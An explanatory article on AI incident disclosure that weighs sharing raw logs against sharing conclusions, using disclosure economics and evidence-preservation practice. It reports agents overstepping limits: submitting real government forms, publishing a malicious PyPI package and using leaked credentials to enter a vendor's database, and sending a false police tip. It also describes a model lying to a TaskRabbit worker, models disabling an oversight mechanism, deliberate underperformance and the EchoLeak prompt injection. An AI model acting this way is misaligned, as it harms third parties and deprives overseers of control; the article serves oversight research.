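# Sharing Raw Incident Evidence or Only Conclusions Between AI Developers and Regulators

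## What an AI incident record contains and who might receive it

When an AI system does something its developer did not intend, the developer usually holds most of the evidence. Its servers store the text the model read and wrote, the commands it ran and its settings. Regulators, other developers and the people affected depend largely on what the developer shares, which can be the evidence itself or only the developer's conclusions about what happened. The choice became pressing in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had acted on outside systems without permission.

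One of the milder cases shows what information there is to share. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked a model to complete a practice copy of a US government form. The model instead found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, once in May 2026 and 19 times in August. A State Department official gave those figures, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The forms were incomplete visa applications, and the department processed none of them. The official said that the model had not compromised any agency systems. Either the practice page had failed to load or the model had closed it, according to Cross (2026) in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*.

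On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department which form its model had submitted, how often and in which months. The next day it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reports that Claude submitted "a sensitive form on a real website" but doesn't identify the website's owner. Anthropic left out the affected organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case for the same reason.

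### Four levels of disclosure

A developer can hand over information at four levels, from the evidence itself to a bare judgement about it. The sample lines in the table are illustrations, and none comes from Anthropic's files, although the monthly counts match the State Department's figures and Anthropic did describe the real-world impact of its cases as minimal.

| Level | What it consists of | Illustration |
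|---|---|---|
| Raw record | What the computers captured while the system ran, before anyone interprets it: transcripts, tool calls, system logs, files and settings | "Step 41, 14:02:09: practice page timed out. Step 42, 14:02:31: browser opened live form." |
| Derived data | Counts, labels, timelines and other material that someone computes from the raw record | "Submissions on the live site: May 1, August 19." |
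| Causal analysis | An argument that leads from the evidence to a cause | "The time-out left the model no permitted way to finish. In repeat runs with a working practice page it never visited the live site." |
| Conclusion | An assessed statement without the argument behind it, such as a root cause or a severity rating | "Root cause: faulty test page. Impact: minimal." |

The second row already involves judgement, because somebody has to choose what to count. A tally of submissions leaves out any run in which the model opened the live form and then stopped, which an engineer might well want to know about. Why the practice page was missing matters more. It may have timed out, in which case the test environment was at fault and the repair is simple. But if the model closed the page, the root cause in the last row is wrong, and a recipient would need the first row to find that out.

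The rawest level is not always the most sensitive. A raw record can expose personal data or a security flaw in another organisation's website, but it may contain little about the company's own conduct. As Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a candid causal analysis may set out when the company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew at the time, which would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

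### Inside the raw record

The central document is usually the transcript, the step-by-step record of one run. It contains the instructions the model received, the text it produced, and each action it took with a software tool, along with the result. It also includes the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers, if the developer keeps it.

Such a document can be very long. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, during which the model alternated between reasoning and acting with no human turn. In one of them the model Claude Mythos 5 set out to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It first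 tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency so that it could buy a phone number for an email account. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, registered on PyPI and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. The summary "uploaded a malicious package" would be accurate, but it would omit nearly everything an investigator would ask about, including how the model obtained an account and what it did with the leaked credentials.

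One transcript is also a small part of what a large developer stores. To look for further cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. A request for "the raw record" could therefore mean a single file or an archive too large for any team of people to read.

The chain of thought in a transcript can mislead readers about why a model acted, because it looks like an explanation. On 30 July, when Anthropic first described three of the four incidents, it attributed them mainly to operational failure. Claude had apparently attacked real targets in the belief that they belonged to a simulation, since it kept writing that it was in one. By September, Anthropic's researchers had resampled the Mythos 5 run, restarting the model from a chosen point in the transcript, editing the evidence in front of it and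 watching whether its actions changed. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims from the model's own statements. A recipient who has the transcript but no access to the model cannot repeat this test.

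An evaluation log is the stored record of a whole test rather than a single run, and it includes the test's settings, transcripts and scores. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set for Mythos 5. In this type of exercise, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The other 34 runs belong in the log too, because without them nobody can work out that the problem arose in about a fifth of attempts.

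The test settings matter as much as the runs. The Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A request to an outside server would therefore be ordinary in the Institute's test but a sign of trouble in Anthropic's.

Some of the evidence lies outside the run. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates the technical context of an incident, such as the agent's actions and any changes to its task or permissions, from the organisational context, which covers design changes, documented safeguards, and how staff approve decisions or escalate concerns. In the visa form case, the transcript might show that the model reached a live government website, but it would probably not show who had decided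 to leave live internet access on during the test, or why.

### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

People who collect or regulate AI incidents disagree about what counts as one. Sidhu and colleagues show that they differ mainly over harm that almost happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts alleged "harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to actual harm, including disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human rights. Legislators have mostly defined narrower categories that trigger reporting duties, such as the "serious incident" of the EU AI Act and the "critical safety incident" of California's SB 53. The visa applications would be hard to fit under the OECD definition because no one has identified any harm from them.

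A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have caused one. A plausible example would have been the model opening the live visa form but stopping before submitting it. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

In October 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance added a category, the control incident, which applies even if the event affects nobody outside the developer. According to Hoefer's summary, a control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and thereby weakens the rules or safeguards its operator uses to confine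 the task or keep humans in charge. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and that seems right, because nobody hacked the model or told it to use the live site.

An ordinary cyber incident targets a computer system or the information on it, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. The agencies do not treat an attacker's instructions to the model, such as ones hidden in a web page it reads, as the primary cause of a control incident. The categories can overlap. For the security vendor whose database Mythos 5 entered, the event was an ordinary intrusion, regardless of what the test's designers intended.

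The victim of an intrusion normally has its own logs and can compare them with what the developer reports. But when an agent breaks its limits entirely inside the developer's own systems, the developer may hold the only records.

### Who might receive it, and what they have to decide

A regulator has to decide whether an event meets a legal threshold, whether the developer's remedy is adequate and whether to demand more information. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies must report and remedy such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force named no penalties for companies that don't comply.

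The injured party has more immediate decisions to make, such as whether to delete a false entry, close a security hole, warn its own users or seek compensation. In a second case from the same disclosure, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay of about two months. The department might have assigned officers to the tip, so an early warning would have been more useful to it than a careful account of the model's reasoning.

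Other developers need to know whether their own models would do the same thing under the same conditions. Anthropic based one of its tests on parts of the attack chain from the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers can build such a test only when enough technical detail about the incident is available.

An outside investigator is a person or body, independent of the developer, that has access to non-public evidence and must judge whether the developer's conclusion follows from it. This access varies a great deal, even when the investigator and company are the same. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report using only the report's internal version. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in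 high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing. For the four cybersecurity incidents, METR's agreement covers transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees whom Anthropic permits to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

An incident record may also go to the public, including customers deciding whether to use a product and legislators deciding whether to change the law. In a congressional letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic to release the incident logs publicly and answer a list of questions by 24 August. It also asked for evidence other than transcripts, on the grounds that a model might reach a correct conclusion and then reason its way out of it. In a follow-up letter, the office said the answers were inadequate. Anthropic published the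 full Mythos 5 transcript in September, so even the public can receive a raw record.

### Reporting, sharing and response

These exchanges serve different purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) helps distinguish. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It defines incident reporting as formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. Reporting generally runs one way, and a law or order usually requires it. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, mostly voluntary and in several directions. Incident response means containing an event and recovering from it, often under time pressure and with incomplete facts.

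The visa case involved at least two of the three, response and reporting. Anthropic disabled live internet access for its agents during internal testing and notified the State Department, though this was before the task force announced its mandate.

The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad mandatory triggers would bury serious cases under trivial ones and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. That worry is reasonable, but the Forum's own members would have to file the reports. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, instead recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses, according to Hoefer.

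The Forum also warns against deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis, because they produce premature and unreliable reports. Anthropic ran into the same difficulty although it set its own pace. It began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, published its first account a week later, and revised the central claim about six weeks after that. Waiting until September would have produced a sounder first account but left the public uninformed in the meantime. A developer that has just found something alarming in its logs faces this problem with every recipient at once, and must decide which level of disclosure each should receive and when.

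## What is lost when only the conclusion is shared

A developer draws its conclusion from the incident record. Anyone else who has the record and can understand it could reach the same conclusion or find a mistake in it, but nobody can rebuild the record from the conclusion. Statisticians and economists have studied this imbalance since the 1950s. Their results help explain when a summary loses something important and why a recipient may doubt a summary from an interested party.

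### Blackwell's theorem and sufficient statistics

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision that somebody might have to make. Anthropic's visa forms can illustrate the answer. The unknown fact, written θ, is either that the practice page timed out or that the model closed it. The raw record X is evidence about θ because some logs are more probable under one explanation than under the other. The developer reads X and writes a conclusion C. If Q(c | x) is the probability that it writes conclusion c after reading record x, then

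P(C = c | θ) = Σₓ Q(c | x) · P(X = x | θ)

Q doesn't depend on θ, since the developer learns about θ only through the record X. If the developer also interviewed its engineers, the interviews are part of X. A regulator that holds the record can therefore apply Q itself, obtain a conclusion exactly as reliable as the developer's, and act on it. It can achieve any outcome with the record that it could achieve with the conclusion, and it may do better.

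Blackwell also proved a converse for the case of two possible facts, and gave a general proof in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). If one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the weaker source must be equivalent to a copy of the stronger one with noise added or detail removed. So if a conclusion drops anything that bears on θ, there is some decision the recipient would make better with the record. "Impact: minimal" may be enough for a regulator to decide whether to open an emergency investigation, but it doesn't help the regulator decide whether to require changes to the model or to the test page.

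The theorem assumes that reading takes no effort, which is far from true of AI transcripts. It also concerns a single decision-maker, whereas a published record has many readers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs a game in which public, verifiable information leaves a defender worse off on average. An AI system knows whether the defender is strong or weak and can prove it to everyone. It has a strong incentive to prove that the defender is strong, because the attacker then stays away. The attacker therefore treats silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack. This is a reason not to publish some security evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

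Some summaries keep all the information in the record that is relevant to a given question. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Once a reader knows its value, the probability of the remaining details doesn't depend on the answer to the question. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent sessions, and in each one the agent has the same probability p of entering an outside system. Any particular sequence with k such events has probability pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. This probability doesn't depend on the order of the events, so a regulator that only wants to estimate p doesn't need any detail beyond k.

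But the count is sufficient only for that question, and only if the assumptions hold. If a single misconfigured server caused all the events, the sessions weren't independent, and the count is weaker evidence about the model than it appears. The regulator would have to look at the record to find out whether that happened.

Pass-or-fail scores in AI testing show how much a summary can leave out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. They used language models to search the logs for tasks that the test might have graded wrongly, then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database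 or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average share that 13 agents could complete reliably over five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was to be expected, because agents tend to fail tasks with wrong answer keys. But anyone who had only the original scores would have attributed failures caused by the faulty tasks to the agents.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally reliable, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy. An incident report that gives only an outcome also leaves out this kind of difference.

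### Five reports of "nothing unusual"

A summary that seems harmless on its own can do more damage when combined with others. Suppose five developers each run 10,000 sessions and look for the same odd behaviour, such as an agent opening a live site instead of a practice copy. Harmless causes produce it about once in 10,000 sessions, so each developer expects one event. The last column below gives the probability of seeing at least the observed number by chance alone, using the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events.

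| Developer | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.26 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.08 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0.26 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 0.08 |
| All five | 5 | 11 | 0.014 |

For developer B, the probability is 1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + ½) ≈ 0.08. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if the probability of it occurring by chance is below 0.05. No developer's result falls below that threshold, so each can honestly report "nothing unusual". When the developers' data are pooled, the same events would occur by chance only about once in 73 attempts.

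A regulator that receives only the five verdicts can't add up the events. Under the 0.05 rule a developer needs four events before it reports anything unusual, so five reports of "nothing unusual" are compatible with any total from zero to 15. Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the true rate is the harmless one or twice as high. The total of 11 is about 14 times as probable under the doubled rate. But five verdicts of "nothing unusual" have a probability of 0.91 under the harmless rate and 0.46 under the doubled one, so a regulator that reasons correctly from the verdicts will become more confident that the rate is harmless.

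The five counts would be enough to correct the mistake. Blackwell proved that his ranking still holds when independent sources are combined, so if each count is at least as informative as the verdict drawn from it, the five counts together are at least as informative as the five verdicts.

The pooled figure is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A regulator that pooled 20 unrelated kinds of event would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one result this extreme by luck. The developers must also be counting the same thing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique of research on whether AI models scheme against their developers, describes an experiment in which models played chess against a strong program. The experimenters' definition of a "hack" included moves that were merely unexpected, which might just be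 bad moves. Totals based on that definition shouldn't be added to another developer's totals based on a stricter one.

With the transcripts of the 11 sessions, the developers could check whether they had all counted the same behaviour and look for a common trigger. Suppose the practice page had timed out in eight of those sessions. The developers would then search the uneventful sessions too, and might find that the page had timed out in 500 of all 50,000. The behaviour would then have occurred in 1.6% of sessions with a time-out and only about one in 16,500 of the rest. From the counts alone, the developers could suspect a problem but would not have this clue about what to repair.

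### When two estimates agree

Exchanging probabilities is more informative than exchanging verdicts, but it can still fail. Suppose that an agent built by one company breaks into a server run by another only when the agent and the server are both in mode A or both in mode B. Each company knows the mode of its own system and considers the other's two modes equally likely.

The developer estimates a 50% chance that the settings matched, whichever mode its agent used, and the operator's estimate is also 50%. When they exchange estimates, neither learns anything, because each would have heard the same number in every case. They already agree, and repeating the exchange would not tell them more. If they exchange settings instead, both learn at once whether the settings matched, and their estimates become either 0% or 100%.

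This is a simple case of a result from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). Two people start from the same prior beliefs, hold different information, and take turns stating their probabilities and revising them. They always agree after a finite number of steps, but not necessarily on the probability they would have reached by sharing the information itself.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such failures are rare, in the sense that they depend on exact coincidences. Suppose the developer thought there was a 51% chance that the server was in mode A. It would then estimate 51% if its agent had used mode A and 49% if the agent had used mode B, and an operator that knew this could work out the agent's mode from the estimate. But this works only if each side states its probability precisely and knows how the other arrived at it. Incident reports tend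 to use ratings such as "low risk". Both 49% and 51% would round to "about even", so again neither side would learn anything from the exchange.

Two parties can agree for a long time while still holding evidence that would change their conclusion. *Rational Dialogues* (2023) describes a conversation in which two perfectly rational people put the probability at one quarter four times in succession and then both move to three quarters. Each repetition conveys information, because a speaker with decisive evidence would have said 0 or 1, and the listener can rule those cases out. A developer and a regulator who both say "25%" may be in the middle of such a conversation, and they could finish it sooner by comparing their evidence.

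### Why a recipient discounts the developer's own verdict

The discussion so far has assumed honest reporting, but a developer reporting on its own incident usually prefers a milder response than the regulator would choose, and both of them know it. Economists call a verdict that the regulator cannot check "cheap talk." *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender in this position can credibly communicate only a rough range in which the truth lies.

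In a standard numerical example, severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows it. The regulator wants its response to equal the severity, while the developer wants it to be 0.1 lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate each one by 0.1. The regulator would expect this and add 0.1, the developer would subtract more, and exact figures would soon be useless to the regulator.

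The developer reports only "low" for severity below 0.7 or "high" for severity above it. The regulator responds to "low" with 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose incident has severity 0.7 would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Below 0.7 it prefers to say "low", and above 0.7 it prefers to say "high", so it has no reason to lie.

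A developer can credibly report more severity categories when its interests are closer to the regulator's. With a gap of 0.02 between their interests, up to five categories are credible, and with a gap of 0.25 or more, none are. A regulator may therefore learn little from a severity rating even if the developer has never lied. Penalties for false statements help with facts, such as the date of an event, but it's hard to prosecute someone for calling a risk "low".

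Evidence that the recipient can check works differently, because the sender can withhold it but can't forge it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this case in 1981, and *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the theory that grew from their work. Suppose incidents have a severity from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and every developer has logs that prove the severity of its own incident. If all of them stayed silent, the regulator would assume the average, 3. Developers with incidents of severity 1 or 2 would do better to show their logs. The average among those still silent would then be 4, so a developer at 3 would show its logs too, followed by a developer at 4. The regulator could then treat silence as a 5. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, a regulator could in principle obtain nearly all the evidence without demanding any.

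Unravelling depends on the regulator knowing that the evidence exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why company managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't harm the business. In the explanation that later economists have built on, outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to show. Suppose half of the developers in the example hold no evidence about their incident, perhaps because they deleted the logs or never searched them. Developers with evidence of severity 1, 2 or 3 still disclose it. Those at 4 and 5 stay silent, and the regulator can't distinguish them from the developers with nothing to show. Its best estimate for a silent developer is (0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.5) / 0.7, or about 3.4, so it treats even an incident of severity 5 as a middling one.

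This applies closely to AI incidents. Anthropic found its additional cases only after scanning hundreds of millions of transcripts, and an outsider could hardly have known beforehand whether there were any to find. A developer can also avoid holding damaging evidence by not looking for it.

Outsiders also often don't know how much disclosure would harm the sender, for example by exposing trade secrets in a log. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) presents a model in which this uncertainty can lead senders to systematically disclose unfavourable news, so a regulator can't always infer bad news from silence. The incentives also change when someone other than the company holds the evidence. Gao and Lu (2024) model an investor who bets on a company's shares before publishing findings about it. That investor always discloses the initial evidence, even though the market doesn't know whether the investor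 has any.

People also fail to draw the conclusion that the theory predicts. In a simple disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A regulator rarely gets such feedback, since it may never hear about the incidents that developers kept quiet. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes a similar gap between theory and practice among AI suppliers, which can advertise good benchmark results while under-reporting safety risks.

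### Re-analysis of medical trials

Re-analyses of medical trials offer some evidence of how often a second look at the data changes the conclusion. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (Ebrahim et al., 2014) searched MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, from its beginning to March 2014 for published studies that used individual patient data from an earlier randomised trial to test the same hypothesis again. It found 37 re-analyses. In 13 (35%), the new interpretation differed from the original article on who should receive the treatment. Nine implied that doctors should treat more patients, one that they should treat fewer, and three that they should treat different ones.

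The 35% describes the 37 re-analyses, not trials in general. Science News' *Clinical trial reanalyses may alter who should get treated* notes that these were all the search found in the medical literature since 1966. Researchers probably choose to re-analyse trials they already doubt, and a journal may be more willing to publish a reversal than a confirmation. Conger (2014), in *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*, an article from Stanford's medical school, states that re-analysis could change the conclusions of as many as one-third of published trials, which is more than the sample supports. When researchers instead requested the data behind trials in two journals with strong data-sharing policies, most of the re-analyses they could carry out largely reproduced the original results.

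A re-analysis can reach a different interpretation without correcting an error, because two competent teams can make different choices and get different answers from the same patients. Of the 37 re-analyses, 18 used different statistical or analytical methods, and 12 defined or measured the outcome differently. A reader who has only the original article can't tell how much its conclusion depended on those choices, so these cases are also a reason to share the data.

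Only five of the re-analyses came from entirely independent authors, so the survey offers little evidence about what outsiders find when they check someone else's work. The best-known example of such a check involves the influenza drug Tamiflu. Reviewers at Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, had at first accepted a claim that the drug reduced complications, based on a manufacturer-funded analysis of ten mostly unpublished trials. After a years-long campaign, the manufacturer, Roche, released its full clinical study reports, the long internal documents that describe how each trial was run and what it found. Cochrane's 2014 review of those reports found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and had no significant effect on hospital admissions.

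The reports contained far more than the published articles but weren't the complete patient-level data. Other researchers who had that data judged the drug more favourably in 2015. Access to the evidence let both sides argue about the same trials, though it didn't end the dispute. These releases were voluntary, and separate rules give medicines regulators such access.

### When a conclusion is more useful

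Blackwell's result does not account for the time it takes to read the record. In practice, a recipient should read it only if the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the effort. If one conclusion in 50 is false, and acting on a false one does $1 million of damage, even a perfect reading of the record is worth at most $20,000 on average. For a minor incident the figure would be far smaller, and a regulator with hundreds of reports would be right to accept most conclusions without reading the records.

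Kirgis and colleagues, who want log analysis to become routine, concede that doing it well takes a lot of time and money. A single log can run to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and an analyst may need to have a leading model read it several times while refining the question. They argue that reading a few logs closely usually teaches an evaluator more than spending the same money on more test runs. This is a good reason for an evaluator to choose logs over more tests, but a weaker one for a small agency that would have to give up other work to read them.

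A conclusion is also faster to send and use. Anthropic could have told the Philadelphia police in one sentence that the homicide tip was false, long before anyone had redacted a transcript. The department could have acted on that warning without having to understand tool calls.

Transcripts are also easy to misread. To judge whether an agent cheated, a reader needs the full instructions it received, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that these may be scattered among the test, the software around the model and the model's provider. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism after researchers told them to achieve their goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. A reader who saw the action without the instruction would draw a much more alarming conclusion about what the model does on its own.

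Recipients may also quote selectively. Kirgis and colleagues mention a test in which OpenAI's o3 model considered in its chain of thought whether to underperform deliberately, then gave an honest answer. A journalist or rival could publish only the first part. Developers have reason to fear this, which may discourage them from keeping or sharing detailed records.

Withholding the record doesn't prevent misleading retellings, though. OpenAI's published safety summary for GPT-4 reported that the model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, and had pretended to be blind so the worker would solve a test designed to keep out bots. The story spread widely as evidence of what AI might do on its own. According to Summerfield and colleagues, people who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing on the model's behalf.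 The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

Summerfield and colleagues compare such stories with the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s, when scientists published their chimpanzees' most impressive signs and the public took them for conversation. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to prove that a chimpanzee named Nim could use language. He documented every interaction, and when he replayed the videos and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a striking example of AI behaviour also say how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. A developer could do the same in an incident report with little extra work, and the recipient would then know whether an excerpt was typical before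 asking for the rest.

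## Keeping the record complete and trustworthy

A recipient who doubts a developer's conclusion can ask for the record behind it, but only if it still exists. AI companies often delete logs after a set time to save storage and protect users' privacy, and incidents can take months to come to light. Anthropic took about two months to notice that one of its models had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If a customer's agent had sent the same tip under that policy, the transcript would probably have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

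### Preserving the evidence

Once someone notices an incident, the developer has to stop evidence from disappearing before it can explain anything. The work falls into five steps.

1. Freeze the logs. The developer suspends automatic deletion and copies the logs to storage that neither the agent nor the staff who ran it can alter. The copy should include uneventful runs of the same test. The times in the logs also have to be right. Suppose a web server recorded the practice visa page timing out at 14:02:09, and the agent's log recorded the live form opening at 14:02:31. If the server's clock was 30 seconds slow, the time-out really came after the model had opened the live form and can't have caused it. In its logging guidance for federal agencies, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns that unreliable timestamps can make a log useless in an incident, according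 to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*.

2. Record the exact model and system version. A product name isn't enough, because a developer can change the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives in every session) without changing the name. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anyone who tested Grok after xAI had reversed the change would have been testing a different system. The version record should also cover run settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

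3. Keep the state of the tools and the environment. This means the files, browser sessions, accounts and network settings as the agent left them. Many tests run on temporary machines, which disappear afterwards and take this evidence with them unless the developer saves a copy. The agent may also damage the machine. Ezell and colleagues mention one that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

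4. Secure the model itself. The developer stores that version's weights, the numbers that training produced, where nobody can overwrite or steal them. Anthropic could rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence only because it still had the model.

5. Document who handled what. This record, the chain of custody, lists who copied each file, when and from where, and who has opened it since. It has to begin with the first copy, even though it comes last here. Without it, an investigator who finds an hour missing from a log can't easily tell a technical fault from a deletion. The resource list on NIST's *Incident Response* page includes existing guides to chain of custody and to preserving digital evidence.

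Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the agent. A developer can't leave an agent running inside another company's network to collect better evidence, but an emergency shutdown may erase the machine's memory. The developer can avoid much of this loss by building an automatic memory snapshot into the shutdown procedure before any incident occurs.

### Which records reveal which cause

A developer needs some idea of what might have gone wrong to decide what to keep. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods used to investigate human error in fields such as aviation. Accidents in these fields usually have a chain of causes, from company practices to an individual's mistake. Their framework divides the causes of an AI agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

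System factors come from the way developers design and build the agent, and they stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. An investigator would need the list of changes to discover this, because even thousands of flattering transcripts might not reveal it.

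Contextual factors are features of a particular task, such as unclear instructions, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when the database limits the number of requests. Its replies would show only that the advice got worse, while the tool's log would show the failed lookup.

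Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. A coding agent might overlook part of a program that already exists and build it again, or write its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available. Ezell and colleagues use the term only for flaws visible in the agent's output or behaviour, and don't assume that the agent thinks like a person.

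The table applies their framework to Anthropic's visa forms. The questions in the last column are illustrations.

| Type of cause | Records that help to reveal it | A question about the visa forms |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs | Did a recent change in training make the model more persistent? |
| Contextual factors | User prompts, web pages the model read, tool versions, tool state and errors | Did the practice page time out? |
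| Cognitive errors | Reasoning, responses and actions | Did the model recognise that the second site was real? |

A model's reasoning, responses and actions can also point to the other two types of cause. But an investigator looking for a cognitive error has little other evidence, and the reasoning may not reflect why the model acted.

An incident can have more than one cause. The practice page may have timed out, and the model may also have ignored signs that the next site was real. The framework is useful here because each cause tends to need a different fix, often by different people. If hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent, the agent's developer can filter the input better, and the company using the agent can block the page.

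Ezell and colleagues tested the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private information, without the user doing anything. The public advisories described the attack but left out details that would explain why it worked. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them and complied anyway. Outsiders also couldn't judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the repair to judge it.

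### What goes in the report and what stays on file

Ezell and colleagues recommend including some of this material in reports by default and keeping the rest for investigators who ask.

| Category | In the incident report | On file for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times, locations and anonymised user and session identifiers |
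| System | Links to public documentation, the exact version, run settings that aren't sensitive | Details of training, testing and safeguards, and a change log for each version |
| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, what access it requires | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

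For serious incidents, they would also let investigators examine the scaffolding code or the model's internals, at the developer's offices or through a special interface.

This division keeps reports short and protects users, but the developer still decides which parts of the log are relevant. A page time-out is a tool error, so in the visa case the most useful fact might stay on file until somebody thought to ask for it. The developer may not have some of the evidence, such as which permissions users gave an agent and how they had set up their browsers, and may have to ask users for it.

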